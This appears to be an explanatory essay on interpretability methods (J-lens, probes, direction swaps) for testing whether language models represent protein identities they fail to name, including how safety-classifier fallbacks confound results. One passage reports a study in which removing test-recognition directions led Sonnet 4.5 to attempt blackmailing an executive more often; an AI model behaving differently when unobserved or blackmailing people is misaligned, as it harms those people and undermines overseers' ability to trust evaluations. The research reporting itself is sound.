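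The other variant, the oracle lens, generates whole phrases and produced the avGFP reading from Haiku 4.5. One model proposes phrases for an activation, and another turns each phrase into a vector. Training rewards the first model when a combination of these vectors reconstructs the activation well. On a test set of ordinary transcripts, the phrases accounted for an average of 31% of the variation in the activations, after a rescaling that evens out their directions. The oracle lens can express "green fluorescent protein" as a single phrase, but its output needs more checking than that of the basic lens because it depends on two more trained models.

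### Unspoken or unsayable?

The J-lens identifies directions in the activations that make the model more likely to say particular words. In an invited commentary, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache stress that the model need not say these words but could if asked (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). The GFP example fits that description. It shows that Sonnet 4.5 represented the protein's function before anyone asked for it, not that the model knew a function it could not report.

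To find a gap of that second kind, a researcher would need proteins that the model misnames even under fair questioning, but for which the lens ranks the right word above the wrong one. Such cases may be rare, because the lens tends to pick up information in a form the model can already put into words.

The model may still have recognised the protein even if the lens shows no relevant words. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of activations that can be expressed by combining a few J-lens vectors, usually up to 25, with non-negative weights. The J-space part of the activations never accounted for more than 10% of their variation. A linear probe can use the rest, so it might recover a protein's family when the lens shows nothing.

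When Sonnet 4.5 read a sentence in the past tense, the output of a tense probe restricted to the part of the activation outside the J-space rose by about six standard deviations, but the word "past" stayed far down the lens ranking. A model might similarly represent a protein's family and use it to predict residues without the family's name ranking high in the lens.

The J-lens can also show a word that doesn't describe the input. The researchers gave the model some JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was in Python. "Python" rose in the J-lens ranking, while a probe outside the J-space still classified the code as JavaScript. If a prompt mentions fluorescence, the word could therefore appear in the lens even when the sequence is from a kinase.

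The lens can also be applied to the dictionary vector of a sparse autoencoder feature, to show whether the feature points strongly to a few words or weakly to many. At most about 15% of features in any layer were closely tied to a few words, not counting features that only promote the next token. If an open model had a feature for beta-lactamases, this test could show whether the feature was linked to words such as "antibiotic" or represented the family in a form the model was not disposed to put into words.

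### Lenses for open models

Outsiders cannot repeat the experiment on Sonnet 4.5, but they can build lenses for open models. Anthropic has released its code as *jacobian-lens*, though it no longer maintains it. Several people have also published lenses or independent versions of the method. *jspace-lenses* covers Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with 1,000 prompts per lens, and *JLence* is a reproduction on four Qwen and Gemma models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. In the collection of commentaries, Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, also replicates some of the findings. None of this work appears to include a protein readout.

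The results on Claude may not carry over to small models. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the findings did not reproduce on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, even though the code passed two checks. Replacing the averaged table with one that leaves activations unchanged gave exactly the logit lens, as it should. The calculated effects of small changes to the activations also matched the actual effects. The method may need a more capable model, or one that has learned more from text.

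A faulty lens can be hard to spot. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* describes four wrong attempts that all produced plausible numbers, and only comparison with a published lens revealed the errors. Before testing proteins, a researcher should therefore reproduce a known readout on ordinary text. For example, the lens should show "spider" on the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is".

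Computing a lens takes one backward calculation per text for each number in an activation, or 4,096 per text for a model of this size. This takes a lot of compute with 1,000 texts, but on Sonnet 4.5 a lens computed from ten texts outperformed both older methods, so a small lens would be enough for a first attempt.

### From one example to a measurement

The invented probe study, with its 20 families and 1,000 test proteins, could also test the J-lens. The researcher would choose families whose functions have single-token names in the model's vocabulary, and write down the accepted words before looking at any readout. They could use GFP to check that the method works at all, but should not count it towards the score.

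The prompt should again contain only the string, because mentioning a concept was often enough to make it appear in the lens output. A second run could ask what the protein does before giving the string. In Gurnee and colleagues' tests, Sonnet 4.5 correctly continued a passage with an adjective, but the word "adjective" appeared in the lens output only when the model was asked about the part of speech. If a protein's function appeared only in the second run, the model could retrieve it on request but did not normally put it into words while reading. The researcher should also test models with and without training as assistants, since that training made Claude represent its own reactions while still reading the user's message.

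The score must allow for the number of places searched. Suppose the vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, and the researcher looks for any of three function words in the top 25 at 150 positions and 16 layers, which gives 7,200 opportunities for a match. If the rankings were random and independent, at least one word would appear for about 75% of proteins. Real readouts at neighbouring positions are similar, so the true figure would differ, but a single appearance is clearly not enough evidence. The researcher should choose the layers and positions using separate proteins, then apply the same rule to the test proteins and their shuffled copies.

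Some words will also rank highly for almost every protein. To correct for this, the researcher can subtract a word's average score over a balanced set of other proteins. In this invented example, the protein is a protease and the scores are logarithms of the lens probabilities.

| Word | Score for this protein | Average over other proteins | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinase | −5.0 | −4.8 | −0.2 |
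| Protease | −6.1 | −8.0 | +1.9 |
| Transporter | −7.5 | −7.4 | −0.1 |

The unadjusted score puts "kinase" first, but "protease" is the only word that this protein makes more likely than usual. By chance, the word with the largest difference would match the right function for about 5% of the 1,000 proteins. The researcher can compare the lens with a probe and with the model's stated choice from the same 20 options. If the probe is right about half of the unnamed proteins and the lens is at chance, the probe can decode the function, but there is no sign that the model is disposed to output it. If the lens is well above chance on proteins for which the model repeatedly chooses the wrong option, something may be preventing the information from reaching the answer.

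Even a high score would not explain how the model recognised the proteins. According to *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, the lens shows which variables a model represents but reveals little about how it computes them. Reading the lens at every position would help identify what the model relies on. If a word for the protein's function appears after nine residues, the model has probably memorised the start of the sequence. If the word rises gradually, the model may be using evidence spread along the chain.

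Dehaene and colleagues suggest presenting Claude with images at different strengths to see whether concepts enter the J-space gradually or all at once. A protein version could replace a growing number of GFP's residues with random ones, starting at the beginning or near the end. If changing two of the first nine residues removed "fluorescent" from the list while changing fifty later ones made no difference, the model would be recognising the opening of a famous string. If the word stayed on the list after changes to the opening but disappeared after changes to positions that GFP shares with its relatives, the model would more likely be recognising the family.

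## Does the model use the identity it represents, and why might it not say it?

If changing two of GFP's first nine residues removes "fluorescent" from the lens's output, the word depends on those residues, but we still don't know whether later parts of the model use it. Probes have the same limitation. To test whether the model uses a protein's identity, researchers have to change the activation while the model is running and see which answers change. Nobody seems to have done this for protein identity in a general-purpose model, so the closest evidence comes from experiments on countries and languages.

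### Removing, adding and swapping a direction

Suppose a direction v in a model's activations stands for some concept. A researcher can remove the concept from an activation h, or add it with a chosen strength α:

    remove: h' = h − ((v · h) / (v · v)) v
    add:    h' = h + αv

A swap exchanges two concepts. Let V be a table whose two columns are the directions for the source and the target, and let V⁺ be its pseudoinverse, which works out how much of each direction h contains:

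    c = V⁺h
    h' = h + V(σ(c) − c)

Here σ swaps the two entries of c. For example, in an invented model with three numbers per activation, the first number represents "kinase" and the second represents "protease". If the activation is (3, 1, 5), removing "kinase" gives (0, 1, 5), and swapping the two concepts gives (1, 3, 5). The third number stays the same in both cases.

If removing a concept's direction makes an answer worse, the model may have used that concept, or the edit may have damaged the activation. Swapping in another concept's direction is more informative because, if the model uses the concept, the answer should change to a particular new one that random damage would rarely produce.

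Adding a direction to a model's activations can show when the model uses it. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude that someone might have planted a thought in its activations, and added the direction for "lightning" while Claude read the message. Claude did not use the word "lightning" until the point in its reply where it had to name the thought. They repeated this with 100 concepts, and Claude named the planted one in most trials. An identity direction for a protein might likewise have no visible effect until a question requires the model to use it.

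### France becomes China

In one experiment, the researchers swapped the J-lens direction for "France" with the one for "China" while Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered questions about France, making the same edit for every question. According to Anthropic, the answers for the capital, language, continent and currency became Beijing, Chinese, Asia and Yuan. All four answers therefore drew on the same representation of the country.

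The edit often fails on other subjects. Gurnee and colleagues ran 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, using four questions for each category. The answer that fitted the new subject became the model's most likely output in 76 trials (40%), and in 101 (53%) when they doubled the strength of the edit. The edit worked most reliably on countries and poorly on number words. Failures were concentrated where the activation contained little of the original concept's direction before the edit. A failed swap on a protein family would therefore be weak evidence that the model doesn't use the family, especially if the family's name takes several tokens.

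Swaps can also change an intermediate step that the model never writes down. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answered 8, but swapping "spider" for "ant" changed its answer to 6. On 50 questions like this, swaps changed the answer as predicted 70% of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

The direction for "spider" might already contain some of the direction for "8". Gurnee and colleagues compared swapping the intermediate concept with swapping the answer, and the intermediate swap took effect about 17% earlier in the model. If it had worked only because its direction contained part of the answer's, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth. A direction for "kinase" could likewise contain some of the direction for "phosphate", so a protein study needs the same check.

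The researchers also tested directions that they built without the lens. To build each one, they averaged the activations over several prompts that implied the same unstated concept and subtracted the average over all concepts. They then split each direction into a part inside the J-space, which accounted for 10 to 15% of its variation, and the rest. Over 90 questions, swapping the J-space part changed the answer 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the rest. The 28% fell to 6% when they held the concept's J-space part at its original value.

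Most of a protein probe's accuracy may therefore come from the part of the activations that had little effect on answers. A probe could predict a protein's family very well from activations that hardly influence what the model says about the protein.

### Spanish becomes French

The language experiment is a better analogy for a protein that Claude continues correctly but does not name. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude eight passages, each with four tasks: name the passage's language, answer a question that depended on the language, continue the passage, and say whether the passage switched language partway through.

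| Task | Before the swap | After swapping "Spanish" for "French" |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Detect an inserted French sentence | Yes | Yes |

Across the eight passages, the swap changed the answers to the first two tasks on nearly every trial and hardly affected the other two. Yet the language's name appeared in the lens output about equally often in all four tasks. A word's presence in the lens output is therefore not evidence that the model uses it for the task.

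The result has a limit that matters for proteins. The researchers made the swap only over the question's tokens, so Claude could still draw on the unchanged activations over the Spanish passage to write more Spanish. The experiment shows that continuing the passage did not depend on the edited signal, but Claude may still have used some other internal representation of Spanish.

Another of their experiments concerns line length. When Claude continued a passage, it broke lines at about the right column, but no numbers appeared in the lens output. When Claude was asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared at 20 positions and it answered 46. Swapping all the forties for the corresponding sixties changed that answer to 65, but did not move the line breaks when Claude only had to continue the text. The pattern held across eleven passages. There was almost no number signal to swap during continuation,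 which makes the null result for line breaks less surprising, but Claude was clearly using information about length that it had not put into a form close to words.

A protein's family could work the same way, with Claude forming a representation close to the family's name only when someone asks. If Claude failed to form it, Claude would continue the sequence well but still not name the protein. Opus 5.5 predicts next residues well on obscure families but names those families poorly, which would fit this account, though the two results came from different proteins.

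### Swapping one protein family for another

To test this on a protein, a researcher needs two groups with different functions whose sequences still line up. One convenient pair is human serine/threonine kinases, which attach phosphate to the amino acids serine and threonine, and human tyrosine kinases, which attach it to tyrosine. Both groups usually have the letters HRDL, or something close to them, at the site of the reaction. The next letter is usually K in serine/threonine kinases and A or R in tyrosine kinases.

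The researcher computes a direction for each group by averaging activations over many of its members and subtracting the average over all kinases. They give the model a new serine/threonine kinase sequence, cut off after HRDL, swap the two directions at every position in the middle layers, and record the probabilities of the next letter. In separate runs with the whole sequence, they make the same swap and ask which amino acid the protein attaches phosphate to and which organism it comes from. The answer about the organism should stay the same, because humans have both kinds of kinase.

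| Stated target | Next letter | Organism | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to tyrosine | Changes to A or R | Still human | Both the answer and the residue prediction use the direction |
| Changes to tyrosine | Still K | Still human | The answer uses the direction, and residue prediction relies on something else |
| No change | Changes to A or R | Still human | The model uses the group to predict residues, but its answer does not draw on this signal |
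| No change | Still K | Still human | The model does not use the direction, or the edit was too weak, or the model stores the same information elsewhere |
| Changes | Changes | Changes | The direction mixes kinase type with organism, or the edit damaged the activations |

The Spanish experiment suggests that a direction from the J-lens would change the stated target but not the next letter. A direction outside the J-space might do the reverse. Finding both patterns in the same proteins would be strong evidence that the model continues and describes proteins through different pathways.

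A swap could change the next letter to A because the tyrosine-kinase direction makes the model more likely to write A at any position. To rule this out, the researcher can compute the directions from other parts of the chain and test several positions where the two groups differ. If the same edit favours the letter most common in tyrosine kinases at each position, and that letter is A at one position but not at another, the edit is changing something closer to the protein's identity than a bias towards A.

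Any sufficiently large change could alter a model's output, so the swap also needs a control of the same size. If the swap changes the activation by δ = h' − h, the control adds a random direction r scaled to the same length:

    δ_random = ‖δ‖ r / ‖r‖

Random directions are a weak control. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction the model uses, with a typical overlap of about 1/64. Gurnee and colleagues also found that in the middle layers, the model's next processing step amplified J-lens directions roughly ten times as strongly as random ones, so edits of equal size can have very different effects. A stronger control swaps the directions for two unrelated families, such as proteases and membrane transporters, in the same kinase.

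Suppose the right swap changes the predicted letter to A or R in 90 of 200 kinases, a random direction does so in 4, and swapping unrelated families does so in 40. If we compared the right swap only with the random direction, nearly all 90 changes would seem to come from the kinase groups. Swapping unrelated families is a fairer comparison, and the right swap produces 50 more changes than that. This is still good evidence, but the effect is much smaller.

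For a protein that the model fails to name, the researcher can add the direction for its true family to the model's activations and gradually raise the strength. If the model then gives the right name, the link between the representation and the name exists, but the model's own signal was too weak or something outcompeted it. If even a strong signal does not produce the name, and the same method works for other families, that link is probably missing. The direction must come from the model's activations over the letters of other proteins' sequences, because a direction made from the family's English name would probably produce that name even if the model had not identified the family from the sequence.

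### No name, or only the family's name

The simplest reason a model might not name a protein is that it never learned a name for it. Many proteins are known only as "uncharacterized protein" or by the number of a domain of unknown function (DUF). A researcher can test this explanation by showing the model three members of one obscure family labelled "group A" and three of another labelled "group B", then asking which group a new protein belongs to. If the model chooses well and does better than a program that picks the most similar sequence, it can recognise the families and lacks only their names.

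Success with invented labels would not be enough, because a cautious model might also do well with them. The researcher should then ask about the family by name, in English, without giving a sequence. If a model can describe DUF3119 from the name alone, it has learned the name, so its failure to give that name when shown the sequence needs another explanation. If the model's training data is public, as with OLMo 2, the researcher can search that data for the name.

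A model may also represent a family without distinguishing its members, as Gemini 4 Neon may have done when it misidentified ASPRV1 as DDI2. If Neon's activations encoded the family but not the specific member, a probe for the family would succeed and a probe for individual members would perform at chance. The researcher could also give the model the sequences of ASPRV1, DDI2, pepsin, renin and cathepsin D. If the model represents only the family, its wrong answers should still be members of that family, and it should give the same well-known member for most of the sequences.

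These results would also be consistent with a model that identified ASPRV1 but named a better-known relative instead. Only the probe for individual family members, which is difficult to train, can distinguish this explanation from the one in which the model identified only the family. The probe's failure on ASPRV1 would support the family-only explanation only if the same probe works on proteins the model names correctly.

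### Names come before letters in the records

A model that learned from sequence files, which usually print the name first, may be able to go from a protein's name to its sequence but not back. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues described an effect of this kind, which they called the reversal curse, in which a model trained on statements of the form "A is B" often could not supply A when given B. In their best-known example, GPT-4 could usually name a celebrity's parent but was much worse at naming the celebrity when given the parent. Models could reverse a relation stated in the prompt, and failed mainly when they had to recall it from training.

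The problem seems to have persisted in later models, since *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* also found that recall depended on the direction of the question. The effect may explain some missing protein names, but this is still a hypothesis. Training data may include sequences followed by their names, and the models of late 2026 may handle reversed questions better.

The hypothesis makes a prediction that a researcher can test with output probabilities alone. By Bayes' theorem,

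    log P(name | sequence) = log P(sequence | name) + log P(name) − log P(sequence)

The last term is the same for every name, so a model with consistent probabilities would give the highest probability to the name with the largest sum of the first two terms. Suppose the natural logarithm of the probability of ASPRV1's letters is −700 after the name "ASPRV1" and −730 after "DDI2". The letters are then about ten trillion times as likely after "ASPRV1", which would outweigh any plausible difference in how common the two names are, so the model should answer "ASPRV1". If it answers "DDI2", it can predict the letters from the name but not the name from the letters.

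If the right name does not make the protein's letters more likely than a relative's name does, the reversal curse cannot explain why the model fails to name the protein, because the model has not learned the link between name and sequence in either direction. The researcher should also test a shuffled copy of the sequence, since one name might make any protein letters more likely. The score requires the model's probabilities for text in the prompt, which open models provide. Under Gekhman and colleagues' definitions, this score is external, so a model could fail to name a protein because of the reversal curse and still have no hidden knowledge of it.

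### A more common protein wins

The model may represent the right protein in its middle layers and then switch to a better-known one before it answers. If so, ASPRV1 should score higher than DDI2 at some layer and lower at a later one. The wrong names should also be more common in text than the right ones. If the model only recognised the protein family, ASPRV1 would not score higher than DDI2 at any layer.

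Another experiment by Gurnee and colleagues suggests that this competition might end before the last few layers. They replaced a country's name with a blend of two countries' token vectors in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers, the activation varied smoothly with the proportions of the blend. From about 38% of the way through the model, it was usually close to one country or the other and switched sharply between them as the proportions changed. If protein identity behaves the same way, the losing protein may leave little trace in later layers, so probing only those layers would miss it. But a country takes up one token, while evidence about a protein is spread over hundreds of letters, so the model might not settle on a protein so abruptly.

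Scores could also differ between layers because each layer needs its own probe, so an intervention would be more convincing. The researcher removes the direction for DDI2 only in the layers after ASPRV1 stops scoring highest. If "ASPRV1" then becomes the top answer, the correct identity was available to the model, but the direction for its relative DDI2 kept the model from giving it. Removing the direction for another protease, such as renin, should not have this effect. If the model instead gives a different wrong name, the DDI2 direction was not what prevented the correct answer.

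### The question does not bring the name out

The model may not state the name because of how it was prompted. If it gives the name when the question comes before the string, and the family's name also appears in the lens output over the letters, the original prompt was the cause.

Gurnee and colleagues also cite work by Bogdan and Lindsey on how models keep track of people in a text. A model can store the same information in one form while reading about a person and in another form afterward, and it can use only the first form to answer explicit questions. A protein's identity may likewise be unavailable if the question comes after a long string and some intervening text. If so, the model should do better when the question mentions the protein again or directly follows the last letter of the string.

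A model may also fail to name a protein because it reasons too little. Naming a protein may take several steps, such as finding a motif, working out the family and recalling the member. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the most active J-space directions from Sonnet 4.5, its accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step fell to near zero. Its scores on school-level mathematics problems held up much better when it wrote out its working than when it answered directly. They suggest that the written steps replaced what the model would otherwise have held internally.

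This explanation predicts that if the model writes down the motifs and family before naming a protein, it will correct wrong names as well as replace "I don't know" answers. If the model were merely cautious, this step would mostly change its abstentions.

### Trained not to guess

Companies can train a model to say it does not know when its confidence is low. Such a model should abstain more often than it gives a wrong name, but still beat chance when it has to choose among options.

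Comparing versions of an open model is a cleaner test. The version from before assistant training has usually been trained less to abstain, so the researcher can give it the sequence as a database record that ends with "Protein name:". The assistant should get the same record, since a change of format could otherwise explain any difference. If the earlier version completes the record with the right name more often than the assistant does, the later training probably made the assistant stop giving the name. That training could also have erased the model's link between the sequence and the name, in which case the assistant would do no better than chance when it has to choose from a list of names.

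Removing a direction can reveal behaviour that a model does not normally show. In a test of whether Sonnet 4.5 would blackmail an executive, Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for "fake", "fictional" and other words linked to recognising a test. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. In a protein experiment, a researcher could remove the directions for words such as "unknown" and "unsure". If the model then names real proteins correctly but gives few names for shuffled ones, it could already identify the real proteins but was not stating the answers. If it names families for both, the edit has only made the model guess.

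In one task, Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude needed J-lens directions in the earlier layers to avoid mentioning a concept, but needed those in the late layers to name it. Removing the directions from every layer could therefore stop the model from abstaining but also from naming the protein.

### Another model may have answered

All of these explanations assume that the answer came from the model under study, which isn't always true for Anthropic's Fable models. Automated classifiers check each request, and another model may answer those they flag. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* states that flagged biology queries go to Opus 5 in most Claude applications. Developers who use the API have to set up such a fallback themselves.

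The range of biology questions this affects has narrowed. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, most biology and chemistry requests went to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own tests, mainly by letting through questions about health and education. Requests that the company considers dual-use, meaning they could serve both beneficial and harmful ends, still went to Opus 5. Anthropic's help page for Fable 5 and 5.1, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, lists virology, toxicology, drug design and molecular design as examples.

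Anthropic does not appear to say whether a request to name a protein from its sequence falls into these categories. Protein design evidently can, because Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports Mythos 5.2's score on a protein-design test instead of Fable 5.2's. The two are the same underlying model, and Anthropic attributes gaps between their scores to Fable's safeguards. These safeguards may block a question about a viral protein or a toxin but allow the same question about a harmless plant enzyme. Missing names would then be concentrated in certain protein families for reasons unrelated to whether the model represents their identity.

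A fallback could create a false gap between the protein identities Fable represents and those it states. Suppose Anthropic's researchers probe Fable's activations and compare the results with answers collected through an ordinary Claude application. Fable alone would name 80% of the test proteins and Opus 5 would name 40%, but a quarter of the questions, spread evenly over the proteins, fall back to Opus 5. The recorded score would then be 70%, and the missing ten points would look like proteins that Fable represented but did not name.

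The applications label each reply with the model that wrote it, so a researcher can detect the switch. But Anthropic notes that after a fallback, the rest of the conversation stays with the Opus model unless the user switches back. The classifiers also check files, search results and earlier messages, so a harmless protein could trigger a fallback because of something else in the conversation. A researcher therefore needs to start a new conversation for each protein.

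Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists Opus 5.5 among the models with classifiers that can decline a request. When one does, the API returns a normal response marked as a refusal, along with the policy area concerned. A script that saves only the text of each reply could record the refusal as an empty answer.

Refusals by the model itself are harder to identify because Anthropic's guides conflict. One states that these refusals carry the same marker as a classifier's block, while another states that they arrive as ordinary text. A study should therefore save the full response, including the marker, the policy area and the name of the model that answered, and exclude any protein for which a different model replied or a classifier intervened. Life scientists whom Anthropic has approved can repeat the questions about those proteins on Mythos 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Fable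 5.2.
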